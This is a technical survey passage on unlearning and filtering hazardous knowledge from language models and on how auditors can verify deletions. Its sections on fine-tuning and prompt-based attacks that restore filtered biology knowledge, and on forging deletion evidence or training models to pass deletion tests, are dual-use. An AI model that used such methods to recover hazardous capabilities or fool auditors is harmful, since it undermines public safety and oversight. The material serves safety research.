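
A model can sometimes infer a deleted fact even when no remaining document states it. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (Khan, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that wants its model to forget a plan to buy BetaAI for $850 million. Deleting the sentence that announces the plan may not be enough if another sentence says the company's largest investment that year was $850 million. Similarly, a NULLs model could still infer some facts that only a deleted article had stated, and an LMLM recovered deleted facts from neighbouring database entries.

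Khan and colleagues propose a rule for widening the forget set. Let $V(\cdot)$ measure how easily a tester can recover the fact from a model. The contribution of document $z_j$ is then

$$\Delta_j = V\big(\mathrm{Train}(D)\big) - V\big(\mathrm{Train}(D \setminus \{z_j\})\big)$$

and every document whose contribution exceeds a threshold joins the forget set. Computing this exactly would take a separate training run for each document, so they estimate it from shared names, similar wording and similar gradients. The exact rule has a weakness of its own. If two documents each imply the fact, removing either one alone changes almost nothing, so the rule may keep both.

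They tested the idea by applying an approximate unlearning method to a small model that had learned facts about invented authors. After unlearning only the listed examples, the model still produced something very close to the deleted answer on about 93% of the test prompts. Adding related examples to the forget set lowered this to 47%. The unlearning method was the same, so the improvement came from the wider forget set, but the remaining 47% may be partly due to the method.

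### Skills that no single document teaches

A classifier identifies text about a subject, but the developer wants to remove whatever text makes the model better at it. Rathi and Radford point out this difference and note that a classifier may miss influential text that does not mention the subject. For example, a statistics textbook could help a model judge a drug trial even if it names no drugs.

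*Deep Ignorance* hypothesizes that filtering training data is better at removing precise scientific knowledge than general tendencies, such as using toxic language or going along with harmful requests. Precise knowledge comes from a small share of documents, so a model trained without them should lack it. General tendencies do not depend on such knowledge, and earlier studies found that filtering toxic text sometimes made models easier to attack. If the hypothesis is right, filtering should remove knowledge of a pathogen's genes, but there is much less reason to expect it to remove practical laboratory judgement.

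What a model makes possible also depends on the user. Bogen and colleagues consider someone who has a recipe for a toxic molecule but cannot follow part of it. A model could explain that part with ordinary chemistry, or supply one missing reaction that is harmless on its own. To prevent this by deletion, a developer would have to remove much of chemistry.

### Three tests of the best case

Filtering the data before training produces the retrained reference directly, so it shows the most that exact unlearning could achieve with the same forget set. The match is imperfect because researchers usually replace the removed data with other text to keep the amount of training equal.

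For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. They used a language model to extract 6,178 terms from papers related to biological threats. Their strong filter dropped every document containing at least two of these terms, which removed about 34.5 million documents, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents. For a weaker filter, a classifier rechecked the flagged documents in the last 50 billion tokens and restored about half of them. Even a version that used the classifier throughout added less than 1% to the training computation.

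| Accuracy | No filter | Strong filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| WMDP biology, without easily guessed questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| WMDP biology, answer options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

The first row is hard to interpret because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. Three other language models answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly when given only the options, so the second row excludes those questions. For the third row, the researchers never show the model the options together, and check which answer it assigns the highest probability. The filtered models score about 25% on this test, the same as guessing. Much of their advantage over guessing in the second row therefore probably comes from ruling out implausible options. However,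 the third test is also harder, since even the unfiltered model scored only 36.3%.

One experiment supports this reading. When the researchers trained filtered models on deliberately incorrect biology papers, the models' scores on the threat-related questions often went up. The false papers should not have taught them the right answers, but familiarity with the vocabulary may have helped them guess.

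The effect in Chen and colleagues' study was smaller. Removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data lowered the model's WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8%, which cut its margin above guessing by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Tests of harmless abilities showed no significant loss at that filter setting. The unfiltered model knew little about the subject, so the result is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a more capable one.

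Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In their strictest version, a placeholder replaces each medical token, and the model is never trained to predict it. An ordinary model matched the largest of these filtered models at predicting medical text with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the figure was about 1/30. On the scale Shilov and colleagues used for SGTM, these are compute penalties of 99.99% and 97%.

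That measure favours token filtering, because the model was never trained to predict medical words. But the filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. As in the GRAM experiments, filtering had a larger effect on larger models. The classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of its labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective.

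### How much fine-tuning brings the knowledge back

*Deep Ignorance* attacked its models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 papers about threat-related biology. The longest attack ran for 10,000 steps and took about 17 hours on two H200 processors. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by existing post-training methods. One such method, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's hidden states on hazardous text, much as RMU does. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged.

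Filtering had a smaller advantage in other comparisons. Rathi and Radford measured how many tokens of medical text a model needed before it could predict such text as well as an ordinary model. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as many as a model treated with RMU, while a model trained with the strictest token filter needed 13 times as many. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, the weak filter lasted 6.5 times as many steps as RMU. The studies differ in subject, model size and measure of success, so none of these ratios shows how much protection filtering gives in general.

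*Deep Ignorance* predicts that attackers will have more trouble getting good training data than computing power, because collecting hazardous data would take expertise and money. That may be true of the most dangerous details, but its own attack used papers from PubMed, a public database of biomedical research.

### Information supplied in the prompt

A user can also put the missing information in the prompt. The same researchers used a language model to write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. With the relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstract, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with the abstract.

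Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, call this reintroduction of removed knowledge "ununlearning" and argue that even exact deletion can't prevent it. In their example, a model has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. If the developer removes everything about tigers, the model still needs "big" and "striped" to understand zebras, so a user can restore the idea of a tiger just by explaining that it is a big striped cat. Removing "big" and "striped" too would ruin the model's knowledge of zebras.

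Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers who want to control what a model does must also filter its prompts and outputs. Their paper has no experiments, so the test with abstracts is useful support. But the test covers only questions that are easy to answer with the abstract at hand, and it does not show that a model without background knowledge could use a stack of papers to plan laboratory work.

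Bogen and colleagues similarly advise policymakers against expecting a general-purpose model that can do "everything but X", because the ability to combine and generalise makes such models useful. They accept unlearning as one measure among several and suggest that regulators ask for reasonable efforts instead of perfect results.

Researchers who favour filtering mostly agree that it needs other safeguards, but they have answers to parts of this criticism. *Deep Ignorance* notes that someone who can find a hazardous document for the model could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This argument holds for isolated facts, but not for a user who has a recipe and needs help understanding it. Rathi and Radford argue that a capable model that lacks knowledge of a subject will have to reason about it at length, which gives monitoring systems more text in which to spot misuse. The extra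 text helps only while the model runs on the developer's own servers.

A model with no knowledge of a subject might also fail to recognise the questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model with the strictest token filter refused medical questions twice as often as an ordinary model and rarely refused other questions. The model trained without medical documents refused non-medical questions almost as often as medical ones. The token-filtered models had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could probably teach such a model to refuse medical questions in general, but not to refuse only those from one branch of medicine.

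### How much legitimate science goes too

A wider forget set leaves fewer gaps but also removes more ordinary science. The terms on the *Deep Ignorance* list include "coronaviruses", "inactivated vaccine", "memory B cells" and elvitegravir, an HIV drug. The strong filter removed any document that contained two of these terms. In a test set that included ordinary web pages, only 44% of the documents the list flagged were relevant.

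General tests are not very sensitive to this kind of loss. MMLU scores fell by less than two points under the strong filter, but most MMLU questions have nothing to do with biology. Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering mainly hurt performance on harmless chemistry and biology. Shilov and colleagues' strict filter also hurt performance in medicine and chemistry far more than their weak one did.

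Removing more documents may also achieve little. In one version of the *Deep Ignorance* models, the classifier rechecked flagged documents throughout training and restored many of them. This version scored 35.3% on the biology questions that are hard to guess, compared with 35.4% under the strong filter. With the options hidden, it scored 25.7%, compared with 24.4%. Each figure comes from a single model, but they suggest that many of the restored documents had no measurable effect on the scores.

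Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents reduces this loss further, because an article on greenhouse farming that mentions food poisoning can stay in the data without those few words. For the same reduction in medical ability, Rathi and Radford's models lost less ability in biology with token filtering than with document filtering. At the usual setting, token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and did not noticeably change scores in other subjects. More aggressive token filters weakened the models at everything.

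Vaccine research and weapons research are harder to separate than medicine and biology because they use many of the same methods. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filtering is poorly suited to such dual-use knowledge, because the developer's concern is who uses it and for what. They suggest offering a filtered model and a full one, as with GRAM, and making the full one by training the filtered model further on the text that was filtered out.

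None of the three filtering studies tried to remove cybersecurity knowledge, where the overlap may be even larger. Defenders can use a report of a software flaw to repair it, and attackers can use the same report to exploit it. Removing cybersecurity knowledge with REX also damaged knowledge of ordinary computer science. Looking for new flaws also draws on general programming ability, which few developers would be willing to remove.

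## How an outside party can verify a removal

When a developer says it has deleted data from a model, a regulator or the person who supplied the data may have only the developer's word for it. *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a 2025 survey of verification methods, describes three parties: the data owner who requests a deletion, the model provider who carries it out, and the auditor who checks it. The provider may be tempted to cheat, because deletion takes compute and can make the model worse.

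### Procedure, equivalence and capability

An auditor can confirm that the provider ran the deletion procedure by rerunning it, which requires the data, the weights and enough compute. Otherwise the provider can supply a cryptographic proof or a signed statement from tamper-resistant hardware, though relying on the signed statement means trusting the hardware's manufacturer. All three methods need a reliable record of the data used to train the original model.

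An auditor cannot confirm that a model matches one that never trained on the removed data just by examining the finished model. The auditor needs a mathematical proof that the removal procedure produces the same distribution of models as training without the data, and evidence that the provider followed the procedure. The forget set, which is the data marked for removal, must also be complete. If a provider wants to remove virology data but has filed a virology paper under botany, the paper's influence will remain even if the provider correctly follows a proven procedure.

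The auditor may instead want to know whether a capability stays absent when testers try to elicit it within a stated budget. A proof about the training data can't establish this, because the model may have learned the same skill from other data. The evidence has to come from attempts to bring the capability back. Anyone relying on the result has to trust the testers' skill and effort, and needs some assurance that they tested the weights that users get.

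### Different data, same weights

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed why the final weights cannot prove a deletion. A training step uses only the average slope of the examples in its batch. Suppose a model has one weight and a batch contains two examples with slopes 1 and 5, which average 3. If someone asks the provider to delete the example with slope 5, the provider can look for two other examples with slopes 2 and 4. These produce the same step, so the provider can leave the weights unchanged and claim to have used these two examples instead.

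A real network has far too many weights for a perfect match to be likely, but a close match may be enough. Computers round differently, so an auditor who recomputes a step normally has to allow a small error. Large batches make close matches easier to find because their averages vary less. If a batch has $b$ examples and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the step from a single random example, the probability that a batch's step lies at least a distance $\tau$ from the mean step is at most

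$$\frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\tau^2}$$

Two batches whose steps are both within $\tau$ of the mean are within $2\tau$ of each other.

Thudi and colleagues call this substitution forging. A provider who forges every training step that used the deleted example has a plausible history of training without it that ends at the model's existing weights. The unchanged model would then count as having forgotten the example under a definition based only on weights.

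Forging has been tested on a small network that reads handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, random search found replacement batches whose training steps differed from the originals by a distance of about $10^{-6}$. The distance stayed below $10^{-4}$ when the search could use only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the training set. The tests covered only individual steps, so they don't show that a whole language-model run would be as easy to forge.

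### Training records and who writes them

A training record lists the batches and includes saved checkpoints, so an auditor can recompute steps and check whether they lead from one checkpoint to the next. Researchers first proposed such records for proving who trained a model, since a thief with only the final weights would struggle to invent the whole history. But a provider faking a deletion already has the real history and needs to change only the steps that used the deleted data. Thudi and colleagues argue that forbidding changes to the record would not help, because the provider could present the forged version as the record of a new run. They conclude that the only auditable claim a provider can make is about the algorithm it used, and that outsiders need a way to check that claim.

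Deterministic replay could make it much harder for a provider to forge evidence of a removal. The provider would publish a hash of the training log before anyone requests a deletion. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it is practically impossible to find a different file with the same code. Each replayed batch would then have to contain the documents recorded in the log minus the deleted ones, so the provider could not choose substitutes. Because the results are compared bit for bit, the provider also could not exploit a margin of error. The auditor would still have to repeat much of the training, and a dishonest provider could have logged a document under a false identity from the start.

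Abdullah X also proposes a signed deletion record called a forget manifest. For each request, it lists the filtered batches, any reversed training steps or deleted adapters, the search for near-duplicates and the results of leakage tests. The signature shows who issued the record and whether it was changed later, but an auditor still has to check that the contents are true by comparing them with the log, the checkpoints and the released weights.

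### A proof of unlearning with shards and an enclave

Weng, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Proof of Unlearning*, designed a scheme that combines SISA with an enclave. An enclave is a protected area of a processor's memory that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to alter. It can sign statements about which program it ran and what the program produced. The scheme works as follows:

1. The data owner sends records to the provider. The enclave stores a short fingerprint of each one, links each slice of a shard to the checkpoint trained on it, and signs a receipt.
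2. The enclave loads the slices in turn, checks the records against their fingerprints and trains the model. It saves the checkpoints on ordinary storage but keeps a secret random number for each, so that it can detect a swapped or outdated checkpoint.
3. The owner sends a test input. The enclave answers with the trained model and signs the answer. Without this step, the provider could later pretend to delete the data from a decoy model that had never learned it.
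4. When the owner requests a deletion, the enclave removes the record's fingerprint and retrains the affected part of the shard, as in ordinary SISA.
5. The owner sends another test input and checks the signatures, which link the answer to the retrained model. A second enclave can monitor later answers, so the owner does not have to keep testing.

Sharding keeps the retraining small, which matters because a widely used version of these enclaves had only about 94 megabytes of memory available to programs.

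Weng and colleagues tested the scheme on one of five shards of a shopping data set, with 56,073 records and a two-layer network. The fingerprints and links took up about 3 megabytes, compared with 133 megabytes for the data. Looking up a record took 0.035 microseconds, versus 12.6 for a tree of hashes, the more usual method. Saving and restoring checkpoints took negligible time compared with training. They did not compare training inside the enclave with ordinary training, so the overhead that is probably largest is unknown. They also left open how to extend the scheme to graphics processors, which large models need.

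The owner has to trust the programs inside the enclave and Intel, which makes the enclave. The security argument assumes that those programs have no bugs and leaves out attacks that extract the enclave's secrets through side channels, such as memory-access patterns. It also does not cover extra copies of the data or the model, so a provider could complete the procedure correctly and still keep the old model on another machine.

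### Cryptographic proofs of deletion

A cryptographic proof can replace trust in the hardware. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) uses a SNARK, a short proof that a computation ran correctly. The provider commits to the model, the list of training records and the list of deleted records by publishing hashes of them. It then proves that each update to the model followed the agreed algorithm, that the deleted record is on the deletion list, and that no later update put it back on the training list.

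Proving that a model was retrained after a deletion is slow even for tiny models. For a linear regression model with 10 of its 100 training examples deleted, generating the proof took 4 minutes and 58 seconds, and checking it took 1 minute and 48 seconds. For a neural network with four hidden neurons, proving the initial training took over 24 minutes. Proofs for two approximate methods were faster, at 53 seconds and 2 minutes 18 seconds, but they confirm only that the provider ran the method, not how well the method removes the data's influence.

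Eisenhofer and colleagues do not try to detect a provider who re-adds a deleted record under a new identifier. A published log of additions could reveal the copy, but another person might honestly have supplied the same record.

In *zkUnlearner*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that neither the enclave scheme nor this proof system stops forging, because a provider may still choose convenient batches. Weng and colleagues had presented the enclave scheme as protection against forging. Whether it does protect against forging depends largely on whether the program in the enclave draws the batches itself or lets the provider influence them.

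In *zkUnlearner*, publicly checkable random numbers choose the batches. With 1,024 examples and batches of 10, a provider who controls the selection can search about $3.3 \times 10^{23}$ batches for a forgery. Public randomness reduces that to about 103 in each pass through the data. Public randomness doesn't help when the retain set contains a near-duplicate that produces almost the same gradient as the deleted example. The system can flag such duplicates, but deleting them may be unfair to the people who own them, and Wang and colleagues leave that problem open.

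For a network with four inputs, four hidden neurons and four outputs, proving one training step on a batch of 50 took under a second, and checking the proof took 0.2 seconds. Proving time grows in proportion to the number of steps. With SISA, the provider needs to prove only the retraining of the affected shards. *ZK-APEX* (2025) calls proofs of full retraining impractical and instead offers proofs for approximate unlearning in personalised models.

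### Proofs for language models in 2026

Proving how a large model was trained is not yet feasible. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed 882 seconds to prove one training step of a network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take about 102 days. Shorter fine-tuning runs may be more feasible to prove. *VRMaaS* (2026) cites VeriLoRA, a system that verifies the fine-tuning of language models with zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing beyond the truth of a statement.

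Liang and colleagues have the provider prove a test score instead of the training process, because proving the training would take more computation. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the loss on a text, and the provider commits to the weights without revealing them. The auditor chooses the test texts only after this commitment, so the provider cannot tune the model to them. The provider then runs the model on the texts and proves that the committed weights produced the reported score.

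For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, committing to the weights took 138 to 206 seconds, and producing a proof for 512 tokens took 41 to 59 seconds. A proof for a model with 13 billion parameters took 131 seconds. The auditor could check any of these proofs in under half a second. These times are sums of measurements and estimates for separate operations on artificial inputs. If each of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions needed its own proof, testing the largest model would take roughly 46 hours on one processor.

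Such a proof would let a regulator test a secret model without worrying that the provider had swapped in a different one for the test. But the score describes only the model's ordinary behaviour, so a model whose biology knowledge RMU had suppressed could receive an excellent certificate and still regain most of that knowledge after fine-tuning. Liang and colleagues warn against treating a certificate as a guarantee of a model's safety or origin.

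### What each design leaves open to inspection

The design of a model determines how much an auditor can check directly:

| Design | What an auditor can inspect | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Sharded retraining | Which shard held a record, and the retraining of that shard | Copies in other shards, and what a shared router or base model learned |
| Linear models and vector-symbolic memories | Stored sums, recomputed from the retained records | What the feature extractor or encoder learned |
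| External fact databases | Whether any entry still states the fact | Neighbouring entries, and facts in the weights |
| Removable modules | Whether the module is in the released file | What the remaining weights learned |
| Deterministic replay | The log, the checkpoints and the result of a rerun | Training before the log began, and falsely identified documents |
| Approximate unlearning | The changed weights and the model's behaviour | Whether the knowledge is still in the weights |

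Stored sums are the easiest to check, because an auditor with the retained records can recompute them. But different records can produce the same sums. In the earlier ridge regression example, the retained examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,3)$ contribute 5 to one sum and 8 to the other, and the single example $(\sqrt5,\, 8/\sqrt5)$ would contribute the same amounts. So, as with forging, the auditor needs a list of records that the provider cannot change afterwards.

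Giving outsiders more to inspect puts privacy at risk. Someone who has the model from both before and after a deletion may be able to work out what the provider deleted. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues show in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* that deletion methods that imitate perfect retraining can also expose the remaining data.

### Checking for a module and checking for leakage

An auditor can confirm that a module is missing by listing the arrays of weights in the released file. This takes seconds and doesn't require trusting the provider's training records. However, it shows very little about the rest of the model. After Jin and colleagues deleted REX's added experts, much of the biology knowledge remained in the rest of the model.

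An auditor can even draw the wrong conclusion about the module itself from the file. A provider can merge a LoRA adapter into the base model by adding its corrections to the base weights, so that the adapter no longer exists as a separate part but its whole effect remains. Abdullah X therefore treats deleting an adapter as exact only if the provider froze the base throughout the adapter's training and never merged the two.

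An auditor can check both conditions at once with a hash. The provider publishes a hash of the base model before obtaining the data that may later need deleting. After the deletion, the auditor hashes the released base model and compares the two. If they match, the weights are unchanged, so they cannot contain anything learned from the later data. This would work for FlexOlmo's public model and for adapters on a frozen core. The check cannot rule out hazardous documents in the base model's own training data.

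With GRAM, an auditor can't check a removal by comparing the final core with an earlier copy, because the core keeps learning while the modules train. This is true even with the settings that make removal exact in theory. The auditor would need evidence that the provider kept to those settings for the whole run and labelled the hazardous documents correctly.

### What behavioural tests can establish

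When the training history is unavailable, an auditor can test only the finished model. In one method, data owners plant unusual patterns in their records and check whether the model still reacts to them after deletion. Weng and colleagues point out that a provider could pass such a test with one model while continuing to serve another. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes that current benchmarks measure suppressed behaviour and cannot certify removal from the weights.

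Failed attempts do put a limit on how often similar attempts would succeed. If an auditor draws $n$ prompts at random from some collection and none of them extracts the hazardous knowledge, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

If 1,000 prompts drawn from a collection all fail to elicit the removed capability, the true success rate could still be 0.3%. At that rate, another 1,000 prompts from the same collection would have a 95% chance of at least one success. The test also doesn't cover prompts from outside the collection, and a real attacker would search for prompts that work or fine-tune the model.

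Fine-tuning tests are also limited to the amount and kind of training that the auditor tried. A reference model retrained without the removed data would allow a fairer comparison, but someone has to pay for the retraining and the auditor has to trust the reference model's training data.

A weak test can also make removal look better than it is, as may have happened in the audits of LMLM's database and of noise-based certificates.

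Providers can also train a model to pass. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose that a provider demonstrate deletion with this statistic:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[\log p_{\text{old}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{new}}(y_t)\right]$$

Here $p_{\text{old}}(y_t)$ and $p_{\text{new}}(y_t)$ are the probabilities that the original and unlearned models give to token $t$ of an answer with $n$ tokens. Deletion counts as demonstrable if $G$ is clearly higher for deleted answers than for retained ones. Three of the eleven unlearning methods tested mostly failed this check, so the models they produced were then trained directly to raise $G$ to at least 6 on the deleted answers. A $G$ of 6 means that each token is about 400 times less likely on average.

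A large gap is evidence that the two models behave differently, but not that the second has lost the data's influence. Even an exactly retrained model could show a small gap if it can still infer the deleted answers from other data. Only the provider can compute the gap, because outsiders do not have both models.

The final system that Tiwary and colleagues recommend drafts every answer with the original model. It rejects drafts with a high $G$ and tries again without the words they contained. This gave good scores for forgetting and made the deletion harder for outsiders to detect, but the system still uses the weights trained on the deleted data.
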